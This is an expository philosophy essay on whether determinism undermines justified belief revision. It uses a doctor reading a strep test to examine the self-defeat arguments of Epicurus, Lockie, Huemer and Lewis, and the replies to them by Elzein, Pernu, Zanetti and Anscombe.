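# Does Revising a Belief on Evidence Require Free Will?

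## The question and the terms it depends on

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people need free will to revise a belief for good reasons when they learn something new. An ordinary medical diagnosis can involve this kind of revision. A doctor sees a patient with a fever and a sore throat. She suspects strep throat, a bacterial infection, but thinks a virus is more likely. She takes a swab, the test comes back positive, and she now believes that the patient has strep throat.

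Suppose that earlier causes fixed every step of this in her brain, so that her training, the light from the strip and the state of her neurons as she read it left her only one conclusion to reach. Would anything be missing from her change of mind? Some people feel that she could not really have weighed the result if only one verdict was ever open to her. Others feel that she did everything a careful doctor does, and that the causes are simply how she did it. Robert Lockie firmly takes the first view in his preface to the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy's *Free Will and Epistemology* (2019). He holds that "to be epistemically justified one must have freedom of thought", where being epistemically justified roughly means being entitled to one's belief. He defends an argument for free will whose history runs from Epicurus, in ancient Greece, to Karl Popper in the twentieth century.

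Much turns on what "fixed" and "free" mean here, and both words have everyday senses that mislead.

### Determinism and what it is not

The supposition about the doctor's brain is a small piece of a much larger thesis. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. Peter van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, stated it more exactly, in two clauses:

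1. For every instant, there is a proposition that expresses the state of the whole physical world at that instant.
2. If A and B are any two such propositions, then A together with the laws of physics entails B.

Let A describe the world a century before the doctor's birth, and let B describe it, including the state of her brain, when she makes up her mind. If determinism is true, B follows logically from A and the laws of nature, and A also follows from B and those laws.

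Van Inwagen requires that nothing about other times follow from a "state" by logic alone. Otherwise one could write "and in ten seconds the doctor will believe that it is strep" into the description of the present, and determinism would be trivially true. Other times must therefore follow from a state only with the help of the laws, and the laws must be exact. If force were only approximately equal to mass times acceleration, determinism would be false. (By "laws of physics" van Inwagen means laws of nature in general, including those of chemistry, but not any laws there may be about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents.) Definitions of this kind are now more or less standard in writing on free will, though *What is Determinism* argues for one that explicitly mentions natural necessity, where the usual one mentions only what certain statements entail.

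Determinism is a stronger claim than the claim that everything has a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), philosophers now generally accept that every event might have a cause even if determinism is false, because a cause need not be sufficient for its effect. The positive strip could have caused the doctor to change her mind while leaving some chance that she would still think the illness was viral.

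Fatalism is the separate thesis that an outcome will come about whatever anyone thinks or does. Cicero's *On Fate* preserves the ancient *Lazy Argument*. If you are destined to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are destined not to recover, you will not, whether or not you call one. One or the other is destined, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Determinism does not imply that calling a doctor makes no difference. In a deterministic world the patient may recover because the doctor prescribed an antibiotic, and she may have prescribed it because she read the strip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, incompatibilists and compatibilists, the two main camps in the free will debate, widely agree that determinism would give our deliberation and choices earlier causes but would not stop them from having effects. The same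 distinction applies to belief, since a fated diagnosis would have been the same whatever the strip showed, while a determined one can still depend on the strip.

Determinism is also different from predictability, though the two are easily confused. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace encouraged the confusion in 1820 by imagining an intelligence that could calculate the entire future because it knew every force and every position in nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, no creature inside a world like ours could have the computing power to do that, and even small systems can be unpredictable when tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Prediction can also succeed without determinism. A nurse who has worked with the doctor for years may know exactly what the doctor will conclude from a positive strip, whether or not the laws of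 nature are deterministic.

Coercion also needs to be distinguished from determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes compelled action as action that an external source forces on a person against their will. A manager who threatens to dismiss the doctor unless she records a viral infection coerces her in this sense, but earlier states of her own brain do not. Van Inwagen designed his central example to keep coercion and determinism separate. A judge need only raise his hand at a certain moment to spare a condemned criminal, but after calm deliberation he keeps it down. Nobody has pressured him, and he is not paralysed, drugged or hypnotised. Van Inwagen argues that even this judge could not have raised his hand if determinism is true. Whether or not he is right, the dispute is about the past and the laws of nature, so the absence of coercion does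 not settle it.

Nobody knows whether our world is deterministic. Quantum mechanics has not clearly shown that it isn't, though many people believe it has. The theory's basic equation is normally taken to be deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some interpretations on which this equation always holds, and others that add a random "collapse" when someone makes a measurement. The question about the doctor is therefore conditional: if determinism is true, what follows for her change of mind?

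### Free will and being able to do otherwise

Free will is the control over what a person does that is usually thought necessary for being responsible for it. Being responsible usually means deserving praise or blame. Theories differ on what this control requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the two most common requirements are that the person could have done otherwise and that the person is the source of what they do.

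"Able to do otherwise" has two senses, and a good deal of argument about free will comes from switching between them. In the strict sense, someone is able to do otherwise only if they can do something else given exactly the same past and laws of nature. In a deterministic world, the doctor could not have concluded that the patient had a virus if the patient, the positive strip, her training and the state of every neuron had all been the same.

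In the conditional sense, someone is able to do otherwise if they would have done something else if their reasons, wishes or circumstances had been different. Compatibilists from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century onwards used a version that varied what the person wanted or chose. For beliefs, varying the evidence is more natural. If the strip had been negative, the doctor would have kept thinking that the patient had a virus, so in the conditional sense she was able to conclude otherwise. This ability is compatible with determinism, because a negative strip would have belonged to a different history.

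The conditional sense is easier to satisfy, and sometimes too easy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a choice between a blond Labrador puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to, so most people would say that she was unable to choose it. The same problem can arise with belief. A doctor who cannot bear to have missed a tumour might be unable to take in a scan, even though she would diagnose cancer if she did. Any account of ability that relies on conditionals has to deal with cases like these.

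This report refers to four overlapping positions on free will. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Many of them think of freedom as the absence of certain constraints, and *Free Will*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of a gun to the head, drugs, chains and psychological compulsion. Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. (The name is unrelated to the political movement.) Free will sceptics hold that people lack the free will needed for deserved praise and blame. Some reach this view because they accept determinism, while others think such freedom would be impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true.

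### Belief, evidence and revision

To believe something outright is to take it to be true, and to withhold belief is to be undecided. A person can also be more or less confident. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) gives the example of someone who believes that one plus one is two, with a credence of 1, and that it will rain tomorrow, with a credence of 0.85. The doctor's credence in strep throat might have risen from 0.3 to about 0.9 when she saw the strip.

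Evidence is information that bears on whether a claim is true. The positive strip is evidence of strep throat because positive results are more common among people with the infection than among people without it. Belief revision is a change in what someone believes, or in how confident they are, in response to new information. Logicians often use the term more narrowly, for cases in which the old belief and the new information concern the same situation. The doctor revised her belief in this narrower sense when she read the strip, because the patient's condition had not changed and her belief about it became more accurate. If he takes antibiotics and she no longer believes two weeks later that he is infected, that is not revision in the narrower sense, because his condition has changed.

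New information does not always determine which belief to give up. Suppose a doctor is sure that her patient has a virus and nothing else, and that a test strip turns positive only when strep is present. A positive strip contradicts this pair of beliefs. She can make her beliefs consistent again by giving up the diagnosis or by deciding that the test is less reliable than she thought. To choose sensibly between them, she needs further evidence, such as how often this brand of test has given false positives.

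Beliefs can also change without evidence. Suppose that the doctor slips on the way to the laboratory, hits her head, and comes round convinced that her patient has strep throat. Her new belief may be true, and her credence may even be 0.9, the same as it would have been after the test. But the blow to her head caused the change, and she learned nothing about the patient, so she has not revised her belief on evidence.

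The doctor could also have the evidence in mind without revising her belief on it. Suppose she had read the strip before the fall, failed to see what it meant, and became convinced only because of the blow. She would have a good reason for her belief but would not hold it for that reason. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it "basing". The doctor bases her diagnosis on the test result in the ordinary case, but not after the fall. Both changes in belief have causes, so they must differ in the kind of cause or in how it works.

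### Ordering, attending and concluding

The phrase "changing her mind freely" covers at least three things the doctor does: ordering the test, attending to its result, and drawing a conclusion from it.

Ordering the test is an action like any other. The doctor could have various motives for ordering it or not, including the cost and the length of the queue outside. Paying attention is also something a person can choose to do, even though it may involve no bodily movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of purely mental actions are paying attention to a lecture and using the time to decide what to cook for dinner. Likewise, the doctor can study the strip or glance at it while thinking about lunch.

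Drawing a conclusion seems, at least at first, less voluntary than looking for evidence. John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), compared the understanding to eyesight. A man can decide whether to look and how carefully, but "what he does see, he cannot see otherwise than he does". In winter he cannot make the fields look green by wishing. Locke thought that we likewise choose where to direct our faculties and how closely to examine things, but that the objects determine what we conclude, "as far as they are clearly discovered". That qualification leaves room for doubt when the evidence is unclear, such as a faint line on a test strip that two competent doctors might read differently. Philosophers still disagree about how much control people have over their conclusions, and they distinguish several kinds of control, from deciding on the spot to slowly influencing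 one's beliefs through the company one keeps.

One of these steps can happen without the others. A colleague might have ordered the test, and a nurse might read the result aloud before the doctor has decided whether to look. The doctor would then revise her belief without having chosen to seek the evidence or attend to it. So even if ordering a test requires freedom, drawing a conclusion from it may not, and evidence about people who choose what to investigate does not necessarily show how they make up their minds.

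### Three questions about the doctor

**Must the doctor be free in order to revise her belief on the evidence?** This question is about what revision consists of or depends on. It has a strict version and a conditional version, matching the two senses of "able to do otherwise", and answering "yes" to the conditional version does not commit anyone to the strict one. It also matters whether the question is about changing one's mind at all or about doing so with justification. Lockie's claim in the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy is about justification, and it belongs with a duty-based view, on which a belief is justified when the believer has met their intellectual obligations.

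**Must she believe she is free?** When people deliberate about what to do, they normally assume that more than one option is open to them, and weighing evidence may involve a similar assumption. But they could make this assumption even if it were false. A doctor in a deterministic world might be convinced that she has free will in the strict sense. Another doctor might come to doubt free will after reading philosophy and still go on taking swabs and reading strips. A doctor's belief about her freedom is a fact about her psychology, and researchers can study its effects without first finding out whether she is free.

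**Must the doctor be free to be answerable for her conclusion?** People hold one another to account for beliefs. A patient may ask the doctor to defend her diagnosis, and a colleague may tell her that she ought to have known better. The word "ought" invokes a principle many philosophers accept, that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. Yet a person might revise a belief well without deserving credit for it, so an answer about responsibility does not settle what revision requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes answerability from accountability, the kind of responsibility that involves deserving praise or blame. A doctor who misreads the strip at the end of a thirty-hour shift may owe her patient an explanation even if she does not deserve blame.

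## Arguments that determinism would undermine every belief, including belief in determinism

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, wrote that someone who says that all things happen by necessity cannot criticise a person who denies it, "for he admits that this too happens of necessity". In *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?* (2019), Simon-Pierre Chevarie-Cossette traces a family of arguments back to this saying. Their common theme is that a person who believes in determinism, or disbelieves in free will, thereby loses any good reason for that position.

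Suppose that two doctors look at the same positive strep test. One concludes that the patient has strep throat, and the other insists that the cause is a virus. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fixed both conclusions. Epicurus seems to think that the first doctor would then have no right to tell the second that he is wrong. But the test is positive whether or not determinism is true, and it supports only the strep diagnosis. Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu, writing in the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy, observe that Epicurus never makes clear why an argument that someone makes by necessity could not still be valid.

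Epicurus also does not explain what kind of criticism he has in mind. It may be unfair to blame the second doctor for a conclusion he could not avoid, but his colleague could still point out that he has misread the evidence. A longer passage, from Epicurus's *On Nature*, suggests that Epicurus had more in mind than pointing out errors. There he complains that the believer in necessity debates "on the assumption that his opponent is himself responsible" for talking nonsense. According to Chevarie-Cossette, the Greek translated as "responsible" means "because of himself", as opposed to because of something external.

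Some statements refute themselves, such as "No universal proposition is true", which is itself a universal proposition. Determinism doesn't, since a world in which every state follows from earlier ones involves no contradiction. But Chevarie-Cossette points out that a belief can defeat itself even when its content is consistent. He imagines Tommy, a student who comes to believe that he will not acquire a single justified belief that day. Tommy may be right, but if he is, this belief is unjustified too. Most modern versions of Epicurus's argument try to show that belief in determinism is likewise unjustified if determinism is true.

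### Modern versions

Philosophers often debated the argument in the 1970s and early 1980s. Knaster (1986), in *How the Self-Defeating Argument Against Determinism Defeats Itself*, lists more than a dozen contributions for and against it from 1969 onwards. Many of them respond to or resemble James Jordan's article *Determinism's Dilemma* (1969). Boyle (1987), in *Is Determinism Self-Refuting?*, calls Jordan's formulation the most persuasive he knows, but admits that the general line of argument "has the appearance of sophistry" because it seems to settle a complicated problem so quickly.

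Jordan argued that if determinism is true, earlier causes fix what each person believes, what they count as trustworthy evidence, and which principles of inference they accept. But these causes have "no assured congruence with the proposition's own merits". He concluded that a determinist whose belief is true is just lucky, and that people who make mistakes have no way of recognising them. Jordan accepted that rational judgments have necessary causal conditions, such as a working brain, but denied that they could have sufficient ones.

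Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen (1972), in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments*, agreed with Jordan's conclusion but thought that he had begged the question. He had assumed that good evidence could not be among the causes that settle what someone believes, which no determinist needs to grant. They therefore looked for a premise that the determinist would have to grant, and chose the rule that explanations should be no more complicated than necessary.

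Boyle and colleagues begin with someone who says that she often finds herself choosing between open alternatives and sees no need to explain the experience away. The determinist replies that his theory accounts for her experience and everything else more simply. In saying so, he appeals to a rule of simplicity, such as Ockham's razor. This rule is a norm about how people ought to explain things, and Boyle and colleagues argue that it rests on a more general norm, that one ought to take the means necessary to one's ends. People can follow such a norm or ignore it. They contrast it with a law of logic, since anyone who understands "both P and not P" cannot accept it as coherent. They conclude that something must account for whether a person follows the norm, and that this must be free choice rather than a cause, because the norm would lose its force if a cause settled whether people followed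 it.

They argue only that a determinist who appeals to a norm shows that someone *can* choose freely, though perhaps nobody ever does. They compare the determinist to a husband who says "No" when his wife asks whether he can respond to her question. His answer shows that he can. If she had asked whether he was awake, a mumbled "No" would not show that he was, because he might be talking in his sleep.

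The argument relies on the doubtful claim that a norm loses its force if causes settle whether people follow it. A determinist can say that some scientists prefer simple explanations and others don't, that both preferences have causes, and that simple explanations are better anyway. Boyle and colleagues ask what "better" could mean here. If the determinist explains it in causal terms, for example as helping people adapt to their environment, somebody will have been caused to propose a different account of good adaptation, and the dispute starts again. This is a fair demand, but it applies to everyone, including believers in free choice. They also have to say what makes one explanation better than another, and adding that people choose freely between explanations doesn't help.

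Jim Slagle's *The Epistemological Skyhook* (2016) collects the main versions of the argument from about the last 150 years, by writers as different as C. S. Lewis and Karl Popper, and ends with a new one. Many of these are arguments against both determinism and naturalism, roughly the view that nature is all there is. According to a reader's summary, *The Epistemological Skyhook (Chapter One)* (2019), Slagle holds that believing either view gives a person a reason to reject it that nothing further could cancel. Robert Lockie's version of the argument is the best developed.

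### Lockie's argument

In *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?*, Lockie summarises the thesis of his 2018 book, *Free Will and Epistemology*. He argues that nobody could be justified in undermining a strong notion of free will, because justification requires free will. This is a transcendental argument, in which one starts from something that even an opponent must do or accept, in this case arguing for a conclusion, and asks what that requires.

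Lockie's argument relies on the duty-based view of justification, which he applies to how people conduct their inquiries. He describes a lazy, conceited detective who leads a murder investigation but fails to seal the crime scene in time, contaminates the DNA evidence and hardly studies the witness statements. The detective then sincerely believes that a certain suspect did it, and perhaps by then he cannot help believing it. Lockie still considers him unjustified, because he did not think and investigate as he should have.

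With this sense of "justified" in mind, the argument has five steps. The wording here simplifies the reconstruction that Luca Zanetti gives in the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy:

1. If determinism is true, nobody can reason otherwise than they do.
2. A person is unjustified only if they could have reasoned otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is unjustified.
4. If nobody is unjustified, nobody is justified either.
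5. So if determinism is true, nobody is justified in believing anything, and that includes the determinist's belief in determinism.

The first step is true only if "can" has its strict sense. In the conditional sense, the detective could have reasoned otherwise, because he would have studied the statements if he had cared more about his work. A compatibilist may well think the detective needs only this conditional ability to be at fault, and will reject the first or second step.

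The second step comes from the principle that "ought" implies "can". On the duty-based view, being unjustified means having neglected an intellectual duty. So if the detective could not have investigated any better, he neglected no such duty.

In the fourth step, Lockie argues that if nobody is unjustified, then nobody is justified either, though one might expect everybody to be. His reason is that the two terms depend on each other. A person who could make no sense of anything's being *not red* could not pick out red things, and he thinks that a determinist who leaves no room for unjustified thinking likewise cannot pick out justified thinking.

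### Being able to, and being able not to

Elzein and Pernu question whether the argument can establish anything about what determined thinkers actually do from what they could not do. They grant for the sake of argument that determinism rules out alternatives, that "ought" implies "can" in the strict sense, and that justification requires the ability to respond to intellectual norms. It follows, they argue, that if the doctor could not have concluded that her patient had a virus, then it is not the case that she ought to have concluded it, and she would have had no adequate rational basis for doing so. But this is harmless, because she had a positive strip in front of her and nobody thought she had a good basis for the opposite conclusion.

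The argument needs a further principle to undermine the conclusion she did reach. This principle is that "ought" implies "able not to", which means that a person ought to do something only if they can refrain from doing it.

The difference between the two principles is easiest to see if we assume that determinism is true and use "can" in its strict sense. People can then do only what they actually do.

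- By "ought" implies "can", if someone ought to reach a conclusion, they can reach it, and therefore they do.
- By "ought" implies "able not to", if someone ought to reach a conclusion, they can avoid reaching it, and therefore they do avoid it.

The first principle alone implies that everybody fulfils all their duties. This is strange but not contradictory, and the doctor can still have concluded exactly what she ought to. The duty-based view implies that nobody is justified only if the second principle is added. Every duty would then have to be both fulfilled and unfulfilled, so there could be no duties.

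Elzein and Pernu use two everyday cases to test whether the second principle is true. Most people cannot hold a hand in a flame for five minutes, because they will pull it out whatever they resolve to do. Since they cannot help avoiding this, the principle implies that it is false that they ought to avoid it. Yet they have an excellent reason to avoid it, because the flame would injure them, and that reason is just as good for someone who could not ignore it. Likewise, most people cannot doubt that 1 + 1 = 2, but it would be odd to conclude that this inability deprives them of a justification for believing it.

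These cases also suggest why the two principles should be treated differently. "Ought" implies "can" is attractive because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible. Demanding what a person will do anyway is not unreasonable in that way, and Elzein and Pernu add that the inevitable may be well worth attempting, especially when it comes about through the attempt.

Another argument for the stronger conclusion relies on responsibility. It claims that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, and that they have duties only where they would be responsible for fulfilling them. Elzein and Pernu reject the second claim. A parent who tells a five-year-old that she ought not to touch a live wire is right, even though the child is too young to be responsible for obeying. If the same child works out that 5 × 5 = 25, she ought to believe it because the mathematics supports it, whether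 or not she deserves credit for the sum.

A defender of Lockie could respond that these are examples of good *reasons* and that a duty is something more. Perhaps there is overwhelming reason to believe that 1 + 1 = 2 but no duty to believe it, because people can have only duties they might fail to fulfill. This position is coherent, but it weakens the duty-based view. If the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 is justified and nobody has a duty to hold it, then something other than duty justifies it, and the determinist can claim the same kind of justification for determinism.

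Panagiotou (2020) has since defended the principle in *A rationalist argument for libertarian free will*. He holds that a reason makes a demand on someone only if they could either meet the demand or violate it, and he applies this to reasons for belief as well as moral reasons. He openly assumes, without defending it, that "ought" implies "can", that general scepticism about knowledge is false, and that reasons are normative in a way that nothing else can explain, among other things. A determinist is likely to reject at least one of these assumptions.

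This leaves Lockie's comparison with red, which is meant to support the fourth step without the contested principle. Elzein and Pernu reply that people can understand a contrast without examples on both sides. People understand "non-existent" even though there are no things that don't exist. A determinist can also imagine a world without determinism in which people neglect their intellectual duties. A careful thinker most needs the contrast between strong and weak evidence, which remains even if nobody could have responded to their evidence differently. The doctor can tell a clear line on a test strip from a faint one whether or not she could have ignored the clear one.

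### Whether judging commits anyone to a duty

Even if all five of Lockie's steps work, a determinist might accept the conclusion. He could agree that his belief is not justified in the duty-based sense but say that it is justified in another, because the evidence supports it or because he formed it reliably. Lockie cannot reply that justification is always a matter of duty, since he accepts that there are other kinds. As Zanetti reconstructs the argument, it therefore needs the extra premise that anyone who judges that determinism is true is thereby committed to there being intellectual duties.

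Zanetti proposes a test for commitments like this. A judgment commits a person to a further claim if it would be irrational to make the judgment while denying that claim or leaving it open. Suppose a careful detective announces that the butler did it. It would be irrational for him to add that he has no evidence against the butler, so his judgment commits him to the claim that he has some. It would also be odd for him to add that he had been careless, because he might then have missed something. But he can rationally say that he was careful, that the evidence is good, and that nobody has a *duty* to be careful. He might be wrong about duties, but denying them doesn't undermine his case against the butler.

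Lockie makes a more ambitious argument about what he calls the last "ought". Someone who recommends giving up all talk of what people ought to believe seems to be saying that we *ought* to give it up. The argument rests on the idea of a single basic duty to aim at the truth, which people acknowledge whenever they try to get something right. Zanetti replies that an archer can aim at the centre of the target, and regard hitting it as success, without supposing that she is obliged to aim there. An inquirer can aim at the truth in the same way. If she concludes that determinism is true and that there are therefore no intellectual duties, she can still regard her conclusion as correct and well supported.

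Lockie expected to be accused of begging the question. In his preface to the special issue of the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy, he concedes that arguments like his are, on the surface, very easy to resist by adopting a notion of justification that doesn't involve "ought". But he questions whether any such notion could replace "ought" entirely. Philosophers have described plenty of standards for belief that don't mention duty, including reliability and truth, and he uses some of them himself. But they have used them alongside the idea of reasoning as one ought. It is much harder to show that one could do without that idea everywhere, including when defending the decision to abandon it. Lockie compares his critics to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who wanted to replace the everyday vocabulary of belief and reason with a new framework. He finds Churchland's claim that "we need only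 construct it, and move in" rather breezy.

Lockie is right that wholesale replacements are hard to carry out, but it is less clear that the determinist needs one. When the doctor defends her diagnosis, she says that the strip was positive and that the test is accurate. She doesn't normally mention her duties, and nobody had to invent a new framework for her to talk this way. Lockie could say that her remarks contain a hidden commitment to reasoning as she ought, but Zanetti's test was designed to detect such a commitment and didn't find one.

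### Whether the free will sceptic defeats himself

Epicurus's argument also threatens free will sceptics who are not determinists, and Chevarie-Cossette asks whether anyone can rationally hold their view. He notes that being rational doesn't obviously require free will. A heroin addict in treatment acts rationally when he takes the safe dose his doctor gives him, even if he lacks the control to refuse it. But sceptics usually have particular grounds for their view, and applying those grounds to belief might make it harder to show that the view can be held rationally.

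Some sceptics say that people are never the true source of what they do, because their motives come from causes outside their control. If so, people are presumably not the true source of their beliefs either, and one might infer that nobody believes anything rationally. Chevarie-Cossette thinks that this argument uses "source" in two senses. Rational belief does require reasons of one's own. Inspector Japp, Agatha Christie's detective, cannot rationally conclude from an earring in the room that the killer is a woman if he hasn't noticed the earring. But he only has to notice it to make the evidence his own. He doesn't also have to be the source of whatever led him to notice it, and so on back to his birth. Sceptics think that moral responsibility requires something like this, and therefore that nobody has it. The justification of belief has a different structure. Some philosophers think that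 it ends in reasons that need no further support, and others think that beliefs support one another. Neither view requires people to be the source of everything that led to their beliefs.

Other sceptics rely on the claim that people can never do otherwise, and Chevarie-Cossette uses it to construct an argument that he takes more seriously. If people can never do or believe otherwise, and "ought" implies "can", then they never have an obligation to do or believe otherwise. It would be bizarre if their only obligations were the ones they fulfil, which he thinks would make sense only for a saint, so they must have no obligations at all. Irrationality involves failing in an obligation, so nobody would be irrational. And if nobody is irrational, nobody is rational either. Everyone would be in the same position as toddlers and animals, who he thinks are neither rational nor irrational.

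This closely resembles Lockie's argument and gives some independent support to the step from "nobody is unjustified" to "nobody is justified". It also shows a drawback of Elzein and Pernu's reply. They can block the argument by allowing that, if determinism is true, people have only the duties they fulfil. On this view, the doctor who trusted the strip did as she ought, while her colleague who ignored it neglected no duty, because he could not have done better. Chevarie-Cossette finds this unacceptable. It is certainly strange, but the strangeness comes from reading "ought" implies "can" strictly, and one can avoid it by giving up that reading or the principle itself.

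The sceptic might accept that "ought" implies "can" in morality but deny it for belief. The rules of etiquette seem to apply even to people who cannot follow them. A dinner guest ought to show appreciation for the meal, and she breaks that rule, though with a good excuse, if an allergy sends her running to the bathroom. The rules of rational belief may be similar, so that a conspiracy theorist breaks them even if he cannot stop believing contradictions. Chevarie-Cossette resists this comparison because having true beliefs seems to matter in its own right, while following etiquette does not. He admits, however, that this doesn't show that following intellectual rules is valuable in itself, so the comparison may still hold.

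Chevarie-Cossette concludes that the charge of self-defeat fails, but that to avoid it the sceptic must either accept that people may be able to do otherwise after all or give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". Both options are awkward, because many sceptics have appealed to the inability to do otherwise in arguing against free will, and the principle is popular among them. Replying that scepticism is self-defeating but true would not help. Chevarie-Cossette argues in a companion paper that it is self-defeating to believe something one knows to be either false or unsupported by reasons. A true view could still lack the support of reasons, and scepticism was interesting in the first place because it seemed to come with powerful ones.

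### Huemer's proof

The American philosopher Michael Huemer first worked out his argument as a student, and journals rejected it about fifteen times before a short version appeared in a book in 2009. He thinks that it simply refutes determinism. By "determinism" he means hard determinism, the combination of determinism with the incompatibilist view that it leaves each person only one thing they can do at any moment. The argument runs as follows:

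1. We should believe only what is true.
2. If someone should do something, they can do it.
3. If determinism is true, people do everything that they can do.
4. So if determinism is true, people do everything that they should do. (From 2 and 3.)
5. So if determinism is true, people believe only what is true. (From 1 and 4.)
6. Huemer believes that he has free will.
7. So if determinism is true, Huemer has free will. (From 5 and 6.)
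8. But hard determinism rules out free will. So determinism is false.

Huemer's argument is valid. The third premise would be false in the conditional sense of "can", but Huemer is not arguing with compatibilists. Elzein and Pernu's objection doesn't apply, because he never uses the principle that "ought" implies "able not to". His fourth step is that everyone in a deterministic world fulfils every duty, a strange result that follows from "ought" implies "can" on its own. Elzein and Pernu show that the determinist can accept this result, but Huemer adds a duty that people plainly do not always fulfil.

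Huemer's argument would work with any false belief in place of his belief in free will. If the doctor has ever mistaken a virus for strep throat, then step 5 gives a false result for her, and it follows that determinism is false. A single misdiagnosis would then settle a question about the laws of nature that physicists have been unable to settle, which suggests that one of the premises is too strong.

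The determinist can deny the first premise, the general rule that we should believe only what is true. If people should do only what they can do, and someone was always going to believe a certain falsehood, then it is not the case that this person should have avoided believing it.

Critics have said that the first premise begs the question, because a determinist would reject every statement about what people should do. Huemer replies that this objection would count against every valid argument, because anyone who is sure the conclusion is false has to reject at least one premise. An argument is circular only if its author's support for a premise depends on the conclusion, and his does not. He accepts the first premise because he thinks anyone who tries to reason about a question presupposes some norm of seeking the truth.

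Huemer is right that the argument is not circular, but the determinist can still challenge its first premise by using Zanetti's distinction between correctness and duty. People who reason about a question do presuppose that true answers are correct and false ones are not. But a child's sum can be incorrect whether or not the child was able to get it right. If the first premise says only that false beliefs are incorrect, the second premise no longer applies to it, because nothing guarantees that people can avoid every incorrect belief. Huemer insists that "should" always implies "can", even for beliefs. The determinist can accept this and call false beliefs mistaken or badly supported, without saying that people should avoid them.

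Huemer also considers replacing truth with evidence, so that the first premise becomes that people should believe only what their evidence best supports. The conclusion is then that if determinism is true, his belief in free will is the one his evidence best supports, which a determinist is unlikely to welcome. But a determinist can make the same denial here. If someone could not have avoided believing against the evidence, then on the strict reading of "ought" implies "can" they had no duty to follow it, even though the evidence did not support their belief.

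### With and without the duty-based view

Suppose the duty-based view of justification is right, and "ought" implies "can" in the strict sense. Then if determinism is true, nobody has ever neglected an intellectual duty. The doctor who dismissed the positive strip was not unjustified, and his colleague cannot tell him that he ought to have concluded otherwise. Epicurus was right about this if criticising someone means accusing them of failing in a duty. The colleague can still tell the doctor that he is wrong and that the test result is evidence against his conclusion.

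Showing that *her* belief is unjustified requires a further premise, either that "ought" implies "able not to", which the example of 1 + 1 = 2 makes hard to believe, or that there can be no justified beliefs where there are no unjustified ones. With either premise added, Lockie's conclusion follows, but determinism might still be true. Stephen Kearns, reviewing Lockie's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, points out that the arguments show at most that nobody would be justified in believing determinism. Zanetti describes an uncomfortable situation in which people might have good evidence for determinism and yet be unable to judge anything without falsely presupposing that they were free.

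Someone who holds that determinism would leave every belief unjustified could add that people are obviously justified in believing some things, such as that 1 + 1 = 2, and infer that determinism is false. The inference is valid, but it rests a conclusion about the laws of nature on a disputed theory of justification. A determinist who is sure that 1 + 1 = 2 would do better to doubt that theory.

If the duty-based view is wrong, Lockie's argument does not threaten the doctor's diagnosis. On many rival accounts, a belief is justified because the evidence supports it or because the believer formed it in a reliable way, so the doctor's belief can be justified even if no other conclusion was open to her in the strict sense. Zanetti reports that most philosophers who work on the subject now favour accounts that don't appeal to duty. Jordan's worry remains, because he did not rely on duties. He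 doubted that the causes of a belief could have more than a lucky connection with its merits, and the dispute about "ought" and "can" does not explain how a positive strip could cause the doctor's belief *because* the strip is good evidence for it.

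## Whether a caused belief can still rest on evidence

When the doctor reads the positive strip, light reaches her retina, signals travel through her brain, and she comes to believe that her patient has strep throat. A neuroscientist with unlimited knowledge could describe every stage of this without mentioning that a positive strip is good evidence of strep throat. If the brain events were enough to produce the belief, it is hard to see what the quality of the evidence contributed.

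A. Aaron Snyder wrote in *The Paradox of Determinism* (1972) that physically sufficient causes, if they operated everywhere, "would leave no room for the conceptual sufficiency of reasons" (quoted in Knaster). A physically sufficient cause guarantees that its effect happens, while a conceptually sufficient reason, such as a proof, guarantees that its conclusion is true. Snyder thought that if physically sufficient causes settled every belief, there would be no conclusive reasons for believing anything, so trying to prove determinism would be self-refuting.

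### Lewis and Anscombe

C. S. Lewis had already made a popular version of this argument in *Miracles* (1947). He argued against naturalism, which he took to include the idea that natural causes fully explain human thought. He compared two men who think that a certain dog is dangerous. One has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other has feared black dogs ever since one bit him in childhood, and this dog is black. Each man's history explains his belief, but only the first man's history supports it. Lewis concluded that a thought is worthless if irrational causes fully explain it, and he believed that if naturalism were true, such causes would fully explain every thought.

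The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at the Socratic Club in Oxford in February 1948. In her paper, which appears in her *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, she first objects to the phrase "irrational causes". Prejudice and wishful thinking are irrational, but a brain tumour is only *non-rational*. People discount beliefs that come from tumours because they have found that such beliefs are usually unreasonable. Lewis had mentioned a man with delirium tremens who believes the house is full of rats and snakes. According to Anscombe, we dismiss his belief only because we already know that people in his condition see things that are not there. Nobody has found that beliefs that come from brain activity in general are usually unreasonable.

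She also argued that the causes of a piece of reasoning have no bearing on whether it is valid. A reader can check whether a written argument's conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what caused the writer to write it. A physiological account of the writer's brain would not contain the words "valid" and "invalid", but that doesn't show the argument is invalid.

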